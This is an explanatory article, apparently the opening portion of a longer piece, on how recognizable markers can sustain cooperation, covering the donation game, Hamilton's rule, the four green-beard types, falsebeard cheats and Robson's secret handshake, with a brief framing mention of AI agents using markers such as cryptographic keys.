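# Cooperation through recognizable markers: green-beard genes, tags and identity marks for AI agents

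## Why one-shot cooperation fails, and what a marker could change

In marker-based cooperation, individuals cooperate only with those who carry some perceptible mark, such as a smell, a colour, an accent or a cryptographic key. Biologists usually call this mark a marker, and computer modellers usually call it a tag. The idea goes back to a short passage in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), in which the British biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined genes that would make their carriers recognise and help one another. Modellers have since simulated the idea, and students of human behaviour have applied it to dress and speech. A newer use is among AI agents, which are programs that act on somebody's behalf and may have to deal with other programs they know nothing about.

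A marker might enable strangers who meet only once to help each other. A little arithmetic shows why such help is hard to sustain without one.

### The donation game

The simplest model of costly help is the donation game, in which one party can give another a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b > c > 0. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* introduces it with the example of John and Bill, who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. If both give blood, each gains b − c, and if neither does, nothing changes. If only John gives, he loses c and Bill gains b. In the literature, those who give are cooperators and those who do not are defectors; "helper" and "non-helper" mean the same thing here.

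With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can expect the following from a single meeting:

| | The other player helps | The other player does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player does not help** | 3 | 0 |

In either column, a player who withholds help gets 1 more by avoiding the cost of helping. A player who cares only about the payoff therefore doesn't need to guess what the other will do. But two players who reason this way get nothing, when they could have had 2 each by helping.

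That makes the donation game a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of conflict between individual and joint advantage. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, define the dilemma by the order of its four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they go to a lone defector, each of two cooperators, each of two defectors, and a lone cooperator. Here they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. The donation game is a special case because a player gains the same amount, c, by defecting whether the other player cooperates or defects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A result proved for the donation game may therefore fail for other dilemmas, and Nowak and colleagues warn against reducing the problem to costs and benefits.

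Researchers still use the game because its results are easy to interpret. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) treats it as the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves. The average payoff per interaction equals (b − c) times the share of cooperative acts, so dividing that payoff by (b − c) gives the cooperation rate.

### Sixty helpers in a hundred

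In a large, well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose 60% help everyone they meet and 40% help nobody. A helper receives 3 in 60% of meetings and loses 1 in every meeting, for an average of 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8. A non-helper receives 3 just as often and loses nothing, for an average of 1.8. The population averages 1.2, which is 60% of the average of 2 if everyone helped.

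The gap of 1 between the two types is again the cost, and it would be the same with 90% helpers or with 10%. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the exact gap for a well-mixed population of N individuals, which is slightly wider when N is small: helpers trail by c + b/(N − 1), however many of them there are. The extra term arises because helpers cannot help themselves, so each helper has one fewer helper among its possible partners than a non-helper has. With 100 individuals the gap is about 1.03. Raising the benefit does not close it, because in a well-mixed population both types receive almost the same benefit.

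A model of how behaviour evolves needs a rule for how payoffs affect its spread. In the version that Nowak and colleagues describe, each individual has a basic rate of reproduction, or background fitness, of 1, and the game adds a small multiple of the payoff. If that multiple is a tenth, helpers in the example reproduce at a rate of 1.08 and non-helpers at 1.18. Offspring behave like their parents, so the helpers' share falls from 60% to 57.9% in one generation and to 55.7% in the next. After about 27 generations it is down to a tenth. The same sums describe people who copy whoever is doing well, so the result doesn't depend on genes. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) uses an explicit rule for copying. Two individuals compare payoffs, and the first adopts the second's behaviour with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(π₁ − π₂))), where π₁ and π₂ are their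 payoffs and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. At β = 1, a helper with a payoff of 0.8 who compares it with a non-helper's 1.8 switches with probability 0.73, while the non-helper switches the other way with probability 0.27, so helping still tends to decline.

Selection favours a behaviour, or strategy, when those who follow it do better than the population average, so that its share tends to grow. A strategy has reached fixation, or is fixed, when everybody follows it. It can invade when a few newcomers who follow it do better than the residents around them. Non-helping can invade a population of helpers, because a single non-helper gets 3 while the others get 2. Helping cannot invade a population of non-helpers, because a single helper gets −1 while the others get roughly 0. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no small group of newcomers can invade it, and in this game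 only non-helping qualifies. Real populations are finite, so chance also matters. A newcomer with an advantage may die out, and a harmful variant sometimes takes over. Where new variants keep appearing, no strategy stays fixed permanently. Modellers then often say that selection favours a strategy if it is the more common one on average over a very long run, which is a weaker claim than saying that it takes over.

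### Relatedness at a single gene

The result in the example depended on helpers and non-helpers receiving help equally often. If helpers received more, the result could change. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009) argues that the most basic requirement for altruism to evolve is that carriers of the cooperative genotype tend to be among others who help. This tendency is usually called assortment.

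The most common source of assortment in nature is family. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies, and a gene can do this through bodies other than the one it is in. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) calls this the gene's-eye view of evolution, in which genes persist across generations while organisms come and go. A gene that makes its carriers help others can therefore spread even if it lowers their own reproduction, as long as enough of the benefit goes to other carriers. According to Hamilton, helping a relative meets this condition when the relative gains more than 1/r units of fitness for every unit the helper loses, where r measures how closely the two are related.

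Relatedness in this sense measures how much more alike two individuals are than two drawn at random from the population. For a helping gene, it is measured at that gene. In the well-mixed example, helpers and non-helpers both meet a partner who carries the gene 60% of the time, so r is zero. Suppose instead that individuals spend half their meetings with someone of their own type and half with someone drawn at random. Helpers now meet helpers 80% of the time, and non-helpers meet them 30% of the time. The difference, 0.5, is r. Helpers average 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 and non-helpers average 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so helping spreads.

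The general condition is Hamilton's rule, which states that selection favours a helping trait when

rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the recipient and C the cost to the helper, both counted in fitness. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, r must exceed one third. At exactly one third both types average 1.2, and neither gains ground. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* applies the rule to brothers and sisters, for whom r is one half, and gets cooperation whenever b is more than twice c. A benefit of 3 clears that bar. Between first cousins, at one eighth, the benefit would have to exceed 8.

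The inequality does not require family ties. Gardner and West (2010) stress in *Greenbeards* that individuals must be similar at the gene for the helpful behaviour, but not necessarily across the rest of the genome. The similarity value is negative when two individuals are less alike than average.

Biologists disagree about how much the rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the rule's most general form covers every case of natural selection, whether or not kin are involved, and that this breadth leaves room for doubt about what it explains. Nowak and colleagues argue more harshly that theorists can adjust r to fit each new situation, and that assortment is always the result of some mechanism rather than a mechanism itself. The objection is a serious one, but the rule is still useful as bookkeeping. In the example, it gives the amount of assortment that helping needs,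 one third, without specifying where that assortment could come from.

### Help that depends on a marker

Cooperation has several known sources besides family. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* defines a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation as an interaction structure that allows selection to favour cooperation over defection. Direct reciprocity requires the same two individuals to meet repeatedly and remember enough to respond to each other's last move. Indirect reciprocity doesn't require repeated meetings, but reputations must spread so that individuals can help those with a good one. Population structure requires individuals to stay put, so that some, such as neighbours, meet more often than they would by chance. Helpers may then end up in clusters and mostly help each other.

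With a marker, the helper looks at the other party and helps only if it sees the mark. Traulsen and Nowak point out that such help can rest on the visible tag alone, without reputation or earlier dealings. They offer school uniforms and tribal costumes as everyday signs of common ground, and the uncomfortable necktie as a sign that its wearer goes along with what others expect. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008) models this idea in a well-mixed population, where everyone interacts with everyone. Cooperators help only those who share their phenotype, meaning their observable traits, and defectors help nobody. Similarity therefore limits who receives help, as distance does in a structured population.

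A marker would put the helpers ahead in the example. Suppose all the helpers carry one, none of the non-helpers do, and helpers help only those who carry it. A helper then gains 3 and loses 1 in the six meetings out of ten that are with another helper, and neither gains nor loses in the rest, for an average of 1.2. Non-helpers, who used to average 1.8, get nothing. Gardner and West show that the general advantage of such helpers is p(b − c), where p is their share of the population, b is the benefit of help and c is its cost. The advantage is positive at any share above zero as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, but it is tiny when helpers are rare. At 1% of the population they would be ahead by only 0.02, and in a finite population chance could easily wipe them out before the advantage had much effect.

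In the short run, the marker lowers the population's average payoff from 1.2 to 0.72, because non-helpers no longer receive help, and they gained more from it than the helpers lost by giving it. But the marked helpers now spread toward fixation, where everyone would average 2, whereas the unconditional helpers were dying out.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer if we measure relatedness among those who receive help. Relatedness is still zero across all meetings because the population is still well mixed, but it is 1 among recipients because they all carry the gene, so the rule reduces to b > c. Gardner (2019), in *The greenbeard effect*, counts this as a third way for altruism to reach carriers of the same gene, alongside recognising kin and living among them. The name comes from an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and a tendency to favour others who have one.

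Hamilton compared selective help to a seed that germinates only after a combination of cold, warmth and moisture that has reliably signalled a good season in the past. A marker is likewise useful only while it predicts what its bearer will do. Hamilton doubted how far selective help could go, since any change in behaviour that benefits the individual is liable to disrupt it.

The example assumed that every helper had the mark and no one else did. For a real marker, we have to ask what ties it to cooperation, so that those who show it also help, and their offspring or imitators acquire both together. We also have to ask what stops a non-helper from copying it. In the population just described, a single such faker, which biologists call a falsebeard, would average 1.8, while the helpers around it would average 1.2.

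## The green-beard thought experiment and its four forms

If one gene produced both the mark and the help, the two would stay together. Hamilton reached this idea by considering how birds recognise their young. Herring gulls accept strange chicks among their own for the first two or three days after hatching, but drive strangers away by the end of the first week, when chicks have begun to wander into neighbouring nests. Noddies, which are terns that nest in trees, do not recognise their young at any age. Hamilton concluded from such cases that animals tend to evolve whatever distinctions make their relatedness to those they deal with more certain.

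Every pair of full siblings in a tree nest has a relatedness of one half, but this is an average. If a nestling carries a rare gene, only about half of its siblings carry it too. Suppose the gene makes the nestling give up 1 unit of fitness to provide a sibling with 1.5. If the nestling helps siblings at random, carriers gain only 0.75 on average, which is a net loss for the gene. They gain the full 1.5 if it helps only carriers.

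To aim its help in this way, a nestling would have to detect the gene in others. The simplest arrangement Hamilton could think of was a "supergene", a cluster of genes that offspring inherit as a unit. It would affect some perceptible feature of the animal, its perception of that feature in others, and its response. He admitted that this might sound improbable, but replied that the same objection applies to assortative mating, in which like mates with like, and that assortative mating has probably evolved many times. Altruism could then extend far beyond the family, though no individual should ever value another's fitness above its own. In Hamilton's rule, r cannot exceed 1, so the benefit must still be greater than the cost. He added that animals that recognise their likes could also direct harm at those unlike them, for example in combat or robbery.

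Richard Dawkins added the beard in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and his bearded altruists gave the effect its name. Suppose two bearded strangers meet who have no recent ancestor in common. Their relatedness is zero across most of their genes but 1 at the beard gene, so help between them spreads the gene whenever b exceeds c. A beardless brother gets no help, although his relatedness to the helper is one half at most other genes. Gardner thinks the thought experiment was mainly meant to show that altruism can evolve without family ties, which makes "kin selection" something of a misnomer. He doubts that Hamilton meant to predict that biologists would find such genes.

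The same logic applies to behaviour not usually considered altruistic, such as mate choice. The geneticist R. A. Fisher explained the extravagant ornaments of some male animals by proposing that choosy females mate with ornamented males and have offspring that inherit both the ornament and the choosiness. Ornamented males then tend to carry the gene for choosiness, so, as Gardner points out, a choosy female who picks one helps spread copies of her own choosiness gene. The genes for ornament and choosiness only have to occur together more often than expected by chance, a condition geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. They don't have to be near each other on a chromosome.

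### Helping and harming

Dawkins's bearded altruist is one of four possible types. Gardner and West distinguish green beards that help fellow carriers from those that harm non-carriers. They also distinguish facultative green beards, whose carriers act only towards the right kind of partner, from obligate ones, whose carriers act the same way in every encounter. An obligate helper might release a food that only carriers can digest, and an obligate harmer might release a poison to which carriers are immune. Neither has to perceive anything about its partner, because the partner's body determines whether the food or poison has any effect.

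Facultative harming may be the least familiar of the four forms, but Gardner and West find it in some models of human cooperation whose creators had not noticed it. These models treat cooperating and punishing as a single inseparable trait. Cooperation therefore marks an individual as a punisher, and punishers harm those who don't cooperate.

To see when selection favours each type, take a large, well-mixed population in which a fraction p carries the gene.

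With facultative helping, carriers gain p(b − c) more than non-carriers, as marked helpers do in the donation game. Selection favours the gene if b/c > 1, however rare it is.

With obligate helping, a carrier loses c in every encounter but receives b only in the fraction p of encounters that are with another carrier. Non-carriers lose nothing and cannot use the help. The carriers' advantage is therefore pb − c, which is positive if p > c/b. If b = 5 and c = 1, the tipping point is one fifth. When a tenth of the population carries the gene, carriers average 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 against zero for non-carriers, and the gene declines. When a quarter of the population carries it, carriers average 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and the gene spreads.

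For the harming types, let a be what a harmer loses by harming and d what its victim loses. A facultative harmer loses a only when it meets a non-carrier, so carriers lose (1 − p)a on average. Non-carriers lose d whenever they meet a carrier, or pd on average. Carriers do better than non-carriers if pd > (1 − p)a, or d/a > (1 − p)/p. An obligate harmer loses a in every encounter, so the condition becomes pd > a, or d/a > 1/p.

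The table gives the carriers' advantage when benefit and damage are both 5 and both costs are 1.

| Type | Selection favours it if | Advantage at p = 0.1 | Advantage at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facultative helping** | b/c > 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Obligate helping** | b/c > 1/p | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Facultative harming** | d/a > (1 − p)/p | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Obligate harming** | d/a > 1/p | −0.5 | 0.25 |

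Obligate helping and obligate harming have identical figures but very different effects once everyone carries the gene. With the helping gene, each individual then averages 4. With the harming gene, each individual still loses 1 by making a poison that no longer hurts anybody, so all of them are worse off than if the gene had never appeared.

### Negative relatedness

Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it harms both the actor and the recipient. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour spite only if the relatedness r is negative, because the benefit B to the recipient is negative and rB must exceed the cost to the actor.

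Relatedness can be negative because it is a comparison with the population average. Averaged over everyone a carrier might meet, it must come to zero. A fraction p of those individuals are carriers, whose relatedness to the actor at this gene is 1. The other 1 − p are non-carriers, with some relatedness r. Gardner and West therefore write

p × 1 + (1 − p) × r = 0,

which gives r = −p/(1 − p). When a tenth of the population carries the gene, a non-carrier's relatedness to a carrier is about −0.11. It is −0.33 at a quarter, −1 at a half and −9 at nine tenths.

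These values reproduce the conditions in the table. When p is 0.1, a facultative harmer that does damage of 5 to a non-carrier gains the equivalent of 0.11 × 5 = 0.56, which is less than the cost of 1. When p is 0.25, it gains 0.33 × 5 = 1.67, which is more than the cost. The gain depends on p because removing a non-carrier reduces competition and makes room for the offspring of others. If carriers are rare, nearly all of those others are non-carriers too, but as carriers become more common, more of the room goes to them. Some biologists therefore describe spite as indirect altruism towards the harmer's relatives.

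The biologist David Queller argued in 1984 that Hamilton's rule does not cover green beards, but he averaged relatedness over all partners. Gardner and West answer that only those who receive the help or harm should count, as with the marked helpers in the donation game. Their answer seems right, since the rule then gives the same conditions as comparing payoffs directly.

### How a rare green beard can spread

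New genes start out rare, which makes it very hard for three of the four types to spread in a well-mixed population. If one individual in a million carries an obligate-helping gene, it loses fitness in every encounter and almost never meets another carrier that could help it in return. For the gene to spread, helping would have to give the recipient a million times the fitness that the helper loses. Both types of harming gene face much the same requirement, because a rare carrier's victims are a negligible share of its competitors. Facultative helping avoids this problem because its carriers lose no fitness until they meet each other.

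The difficulty shrinks when individuals tend to stay where they were born, because a gene can be rare in the world and common in one place. Gardner and West work this out for a population divided into a very large number of patches. In each generation an average of M individuals per patch are migrants from elsewhere. When patches are large and migration is rare, a vanishingly rare gene can invade under these conditions:

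- facultative helping: b/c > 1;
- obligate helping: b/c > 2 + 2M;
- facultative harming: d/a > 1 + 2M;
- obligate harming: d/a > 2 + 2M.

With one migrant per patch per generation, the thresholds for the last three are 4, 3 and 4, and a ratio of 5 exceeds them all. With two migrants, the thresholds rise to 6, 5 and 6, and the same ratio exceeds none of them, so a small increase in migration can keep a green beard from getting started.

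The gene can invade because the average carrier lives on a patch where a fraction 1/(1 + 2M) of the inhabitants carry it. With M = 1 that is one third, even if carriers are one in a million overall. Obligate helping then needs a ratio of 4, rather than the 3 it would need in a well-mixed population where a third were carriers, because the offspring of helped carriers compete with other carriers' offspring for the same places. In the same model, this competition is strong enough that limited migration does nothing to promote indiscriminate help to neighbours. Limited migration concentrates carriers locally, but the gene spreads because it affects carriers and non-carriers differently.

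### Green beards and armpits

Many animals favour others that look or smell like them. This is phenotype matching, which Dawkins named the armpit effect to distinguish it from the green-beard effect. An animal that is kind to neighbours with a smell like its own is using smell as evidence of common ancestry.

Hamilton described this too, a few pages before the supergene. Where animals move little, neighbours are relatives and tend to look alike, so an animal that fights familiar-looking rivals less fiercely usually spares its kin. He predicted that in territorial birds that seldom move, the rivals that differ most in plumage and song would fight most fiercely, but he knew of little evidence either way.

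Phenotype matching and green-beard recognition differ when unrelated strangers happen to share the mark. If two animals smell alike by coincidence, help between them doesn't favour a gene for helping those who smell alike, because the recipient is no more likely than anyone else to carry it. Two strangers with green beards do share the gene for helping, because the beard comes from that gene or from one inherited with it. According to Gardner and West, phenotype matching identifies partners who are similar across most of the genome, whereas a green beard identifies partners who are similar at one gene and its close neighbours.

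Researchers do not always use the term so strictly. In 2006 Jansen and van Baalen published a model in which separate genes, not closely linked, control the beard and the helping, and they concluded that green beards have much wider scope than biologists had assumed. Gardner and West reply that such a model is about kin recognition. The distinction matters because the mark predicts help for a different reason in each case. With phenotype matching, the connection between mark and help depends on common descent, and it weakens if relatives scatter and mix with strangers who look the same. A green beard can work among strangers, but only while the beard and the helping stay together.

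### Conflict with the rest of the genome

A green-beard gene makes its carrier give up some of its own fitness to help someone who may share no other gene with it. This appears only to harm the carrier's other genes, so Dawkins and others classed green-beard genes as outlaws, genes that benefit while harming the rest of the genome. In a review of Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype*, the statistician Shalizi explains that an organism's genes normally benefit from the same things, because either all of them get reproduced or none do. When one gene gets round this arrangement, selection favours any unlinked gene that suppresses it, an effect known as the "parliament of genes".

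Whether green beards count as outlaw genes depends on how conflict is defined. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) treat each gene as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness, which includes its effects on copies of itself in other bodies, and define genes as being in conflict when their interests, in this sense, differ. Under this definition, a green beard is in conflict with other genes if selection would favour its suppression by a gene elsewhere in the genome but not by a change in the beard gene itself.

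Gardner and West apply this test to a population in which everyone already has the green beard. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, everyone gains 2 on average. Suppose a new gene elsewhere in the genome blocks both the beard and the helping. Its first carriers avoid the loss of 1 but miss the gain of 3, so their net gain is 0 and the suppressor dies out. The older argument included the fitness that the other genes lose by giving help but left out what they gain by receiving it. A suppressor that blocks only the helping would do better, because its carriers keep the beard and gain 3. But carriers of a mutation in the beard gene with the same effect would also gain 3. Selection therefore acts in the same direction at both locations in the genome, and Gardner and West conclude that green beards are not outlaws.

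That conclusion was too general. Biernaskie, West and Gardner (2011), in *Are greenbeards intragenomic outlaws?*, modelled selection at different places in the genome. They confirmed that in many cases it acts in the same direction everywhere, but found that it can act in opposite directions when relatives interact. Suppose a bearded animal has a beardless full sibling, and the payoffs are the same as before. The beard gene gains nothing from help to that sibling, who has no copy of it. An unrelated gene elsewhere in the helper's genome has a relatedness of one half to the sibling, so by Hamilton's rule it gains 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 from the help. Gardner describes this kind of case, in which selection favours other genes that restore the help the green beard withholds. Dawkins's charge thus holds in some families, but because the green beard denies help to kin rather than, as he argued, because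 it gives help to strangers.

### Rare, or just hard to see

For a long time hardly anyone expected to find a green beard in nature. A gene would have to produce a visible mark, the ability to recognise it, and the right behaviour towards those who have it, and it is hard to imagine a mutation that does all three. Even if one did, a falsebeard would do better. Dawkins wrote in 1982 that green beards would not exist, but Gardner and West note that a few pages later he described a gall-forming bacterium that they count as an example of obligate helping.

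An obligate green beard needs no sense organs. In single cells, one sticky surface protein can be the mark, the means of recognition and the start of cooperation. This weakens the objection about three jobs, which depends on taking the beard too literally.

Biologists might also overlook green beards that do exist. If falsebeards do not appear, selection tends to carry a successful green beard to fixation, which leaves no non-carriers for comparison. Facultative and obligate helpers then both look like animals that help indiscriminately. An obligate harmer still makes its poison, but observers never see it hurt anyone. A facultative harmer has nobody left to attack, so the gene has no visible effect.

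The known cases should therefore come mainly from species in which something keeps non-carriers in the population. In the red fire ant, for example, the harming version of the gene kills ants that inherit two copies, so it cannot reach fixation. Most of the other known examples are in microbes. Gardner and West suggest that the link between genes and traits is simpler in microbes, so a beard may be harder to separate from the behaviour. But a fixed green beard is also easiest to detect in microbes, because researchers can delete the gene from some cells, mix those cells with carriers and watch how the carriers treat them.

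## How cheats who fake the marker break the system

A facultative-helping green beard can spread even when it is rare, as long as everyone with the beard also helps. If some do not, the well-mixed population now has three types. A share g are true green beards, who help anyone with the marker. A share f are falsebeards, who show the marker but help nobody. The rest have no marker and help nobody.

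A true green beard receives b whenever it meets another true green beard, which happens in a fraction g of its encounters. It pays c whenever it meets a partner with the marker, which happens in a fraction g + f. A falsebeard receives the same help and pays nothing. The average payoffs are therefore:

- true green beards: bg − c(g + f);
- falsebeards: bg;
- unmarked non-helpers: 0.

Falsebeards always do better than true green beards, by c(g + f). As with unconditional helpers, raising b does not close this gap. The gap is largest when everyone has the marker, so falsebeards have the greatest advantage over green beards where the green beard has spread most. Gardner and West likewise find that selection favours falsebeards however common or rare they are.

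### A hundred generations with falsebeards

Take the earlier population in which 60% had the marker, with b = 3 and c = 1, but let one individual in a hundred be a falsebeard. Then g = 0.59 and f = 0.01. True green beards average 1.77 − 0.60 = 1.17, falsebeards average 1.77, and unmarked individuals get nothing. If the rate of reproduction is again 1 plus a tenth of the payoff, the shares change as follows:

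| Generation | True green beards | Falsebeards | Unmarked | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 1% | 40% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 91% | 6% | 3% | 1.75 |
| 40 | 74% | 25% | under 1% | 1.49 |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | under 1% | 0.66 |
| 80 | 6% | 94% | under 1% | 0.12 |
| 100 | under 1% | 99% | under 1% | 0.02 |

For the first 20 generations, true green beards become more common and the average payoff more than doubles, because both marked types are displacing the unmarked. But once few unmarked individuals are left, falsebeards can spread only at the expense of true green beards. From generation 53, falsebeards outnumber true green beards.

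As the true green beards die out, helping stops, and falsebeards and unmarked individuals both end up with a payoff of zero. Selection then favours neither type, and their shares stop changing. About 9,999 in 10,000 individuals still have the marker, but it no longer predicts help. True green beards cannot spread again using the same marker, because a single one among falsebeards would lose 1 in every encounter and get nothing in return.

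In a finite population, chance can delay the collapse by wiping out the first falsebeard, but the next one has the same advantage.

### When some fakes fail

So far, every fake has worked and cost nothing. Suppose instead that true bearers accept a genuine marker with probability a and a faked one with probability s, and that they help only those they accept. A faker pays k to display the marker. If nearly everyone is a true bearer, each true bearer receives b and pays c in a fraction a of its encounters, for an average of a(b − c). A rare faker averages sb − k. True bearers therefore do better if

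a(b − c) > sb − k.

With b = 3, c = 1, a = 1 and k = 0, this becomes 2 > 3s, so the marker holds if true bearers accept fewer than two fakes in three. Recognition can be this poor because a faker saves only 1 by not helping but loses 3 whenever someone rejects it. With a benefit of only 1.5, the limit would be one fake in three. Rejecting genuine markers also lowers the limit. If the benefit is 3 and true bearers reject a quarter of genuine markers, the marker holds only if they accept fewer than half of the fakes.

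If true bearers cannot tell fakes from genuine markers at all, s equals a and the condition becomes k > ac. The faker must then lose more by faking than it saves by not helping.

The inequality is a calculation made in this text, not a published result, and it assumes that:

- the population is large and well mixed, and no two individuals meet twice;
- fakers are rare, and almost everyone else is a true bearer;
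- a genuine marker costs its bearer nothing;
- a faker pays k in every encounter, whether or not the fake works;
- fakers never help;
- a and s stay the same over time.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. The more often a faker succeeds, the more offspring it leaves, so s will tend to rise unless true bearers get better at spotting fakes. Signalling theory deals with whether anything can keep k high.

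The assumption that fakers are rare matters too, because true bearers waste help on every faker they accept. Suppose true bearers accept all genuine markers and half of the fakes, fakers lose nothing by faking, and everyone is either a true bearer or a faker. True bearers then average 2g − 0.5f and fakers average 1.5g, so true bearers do better only while they are the majority. The marker would survive a few fakers, but it would fail if enough arrived at once to outnumber the true bearers.

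### Losing the behaviour and copying the marker

A falsebeard can arise either when a true green beard's descendant loses the helping behaviour but keeps the marker, or when an individual with no green-beard ancestry copies the marker.

A descendant that has lost the helping behaviour still has a genuine marker, so s equals a. The marker also puts it at no extra disadvantage, so k is zero. The inequality then cannot hold, and better recognition does not prevent the cheating. The risk depends on how easily offspring can inherit the marker without the behaviour. If separate genes produce them, recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, can give offspring the marker gene without the helping gene. Linkage makes this rarer, since genes close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together.

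But linkage doesn't stop a mutation from disabling the helping gene, or a gene elsewhere in the genome from suppressing the help. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* concludes that green-beard altruism should not last long in evolutionary terms. The best protection is a single gene whose product is both the marker and the means of helping, because a mutation that destroys one will often destroy the other.

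Genes can also stay associated without being close together on a chromosome. In side-blotched lizards, males with two copies of a particular gene variant have blue throats, recognise each other by them, and guard mates in cooperative pairs. According to Gardner and West, separate genes control the colour and the cooperation, but strong selection on the combination keeps them associated.

Trubenová and Hager (2019), in *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, calculated how strong the association has to be for altruism to evolve among unrelated individuals. In their model, the marker and altruism both vary by degrees, and individuals are more altruistic in groups whose members show more of the marker. When the two traits are equally variable, the correlation between them must exceed

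cost ÷ [(N − 1) × benefit × strength of response],

where N is the group size. The response is how much a group member's marker increases altruism in the others. With groups of 15, equal cost and benefit, and a response of 1, a correlation above 0.07 is enough. With a response of 0.1, it must be above 0.71. With a response of 0.01, altruism cannot evolve, because the required correlation would be greater than 1.

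Trubenová and Hager also tested how well the altruism resisted cheats. They let simulated populations evolve for 500 generations, added one individual with a strong marker and little altruism, and ran the simulation for another 500. The initial correlation between marker and altruism had no visible effect on how often the cheat's descendants took over. This makes sense, because a correlation among the residents doesn't stop a newcomer from combining a strong marker with little altruism. The model is only a loose version of a green beard, however, because its altruists treat all group members alike, whether or not those members have the marker.

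The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells gather into cooperative fruiting bodies, provides a real case of losing the behaviour. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* reports that cells with a disabled tgrB1 gene cheat when mixed with normal cells. Cells that also lack the partner gene tgrC1 do not cheat, because cheating requires a compatible signal from that gene. The cheating mutations have not been found in the natural strains sequenced so far. The researchers think selection removes them when mutant cells develop only among themselves, since they then produce few spores. This would seldom happen to rare mutants in a well-mixed population.

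Linkage does not protect against an individual that copies the marker, because the copier never had the helping gene. The defences are good recognition, which lowers s, and a marker that is hard to imitate, which raises k. Gardner and West criticise several explanations of human cooperation for ignoring this problem. One of these explanations is that cooperators find each other because they smile and laugh more, but a non-cooperator could presumably learn to smile too.

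### The secret handshake

A new marker can also start cooperation in a population where nobody cooperates. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, showed this with the "secret handshake", in which a mutant gives a signal that doesn't lower its payoff and looks for the same signal in others. It behaves like the residents towards anyone who doesn't give the signal, but switches to a behaviour with a higher joint payoff when it meets another signaller.

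Robson illustrated this with a coordination game, in which players do best by making the same choice. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. In a population that always chooses A, a mutant that always chooses B gets nothing. A mutant with a handshake chooses A with the residents and gets 1, as they do, but chooses B with other signallers and gets 2, so it spreads. Once everyone gives the signal and chooses B, a faker who gives the signal and then chooses A gets nothing.

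In the donation game, the handshake works just as well at first. The mutants defect against residents, so they do no worse than anyone else, and they gain b − c whenever they meet each other. With b = 3 and c = 1, a population of defectors can become one in which everyone gets 2. But a falsebeard, a mutant that gives the signal and then defects, gets 3 and spreads for the same reason. Robson concluded that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the better outcome can be reached only temporarily. He was more optimistic about repeated games, where his argument seemed to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable".

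Residents must also be unable to exploit the handshake. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) describes it as a message that residents either do not see or do not benefit from seeing. If some residents already gave the signal while defecting, the first cooperators would help defectors from the start.

### How long cooperation lasts

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied a population in which cooperators with a new handshake can invade after fakers have ruined the old one, so the cycle can repeat. They found that, as the probability of mutation approaches zero, cooperation occurs half the time on average. Because the population then spends nearly all its time waiting for the next successful mutant, this implies that the average wait for a faker is about as long as the wait for a new handshake.

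In the version they published in 2001, Wiseman and Yilankaya make the weaker claim that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time. The temporary phase Robson described can therefore recur indefinitely, but its share of the time depends on the details of the model.

In the simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last a long time. It generally did better when mutual cooperation brought a much larger reward than mutual defection and when defecting against a cooperator brought little extra. In some cases, though, a larger reward for defecting against a cooperator led to more cooperation.

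In that model, signalling could lower the sender's payoff. When it does, fakers who meet only each other get no help and do worse than defectors who don't signal. The marker then disappears along with the help, unlike the marker in the table, which carries no such penalty. Once the marker is gone, the same signal could work again as a new handshake.

Cooperation and cheating can also coexist. In the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma simulated in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), cooperation is less common than defection but stays well above zero. Most encounters are between a cooperator and a defector, and mutual cooperation is fairly rare. In the stag hunt, a coordination game in which players do best by hunting together, the same signalling mechanism leads almost the whole population to cooperate. This fits Robson's distinction between games in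 which a faker gains and games in which it loses.

Experiments with people show a similar decline when the signal is only talk. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) reviews laboratory studies in which participants could exchange free, non-binding messages before playing. The messages increased cooperation in one-shot games at first, but the effect wore off unless the same people played together repeatedly. The paper also models such messages in a population where players interact only locally, and where as many as seven of the eight possible strategies can coexist stably.

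## Green-beard genes found in ants, amoebae, yeast and bacteria

Biologists have proposed a growing list of candidate green-beard genes, although such genes should be hard to find in nature if falsebeards always do better than true green beards. Most of the candidates are in microbes, but the best-known example is in an ant.

### Queen killing in fire ants

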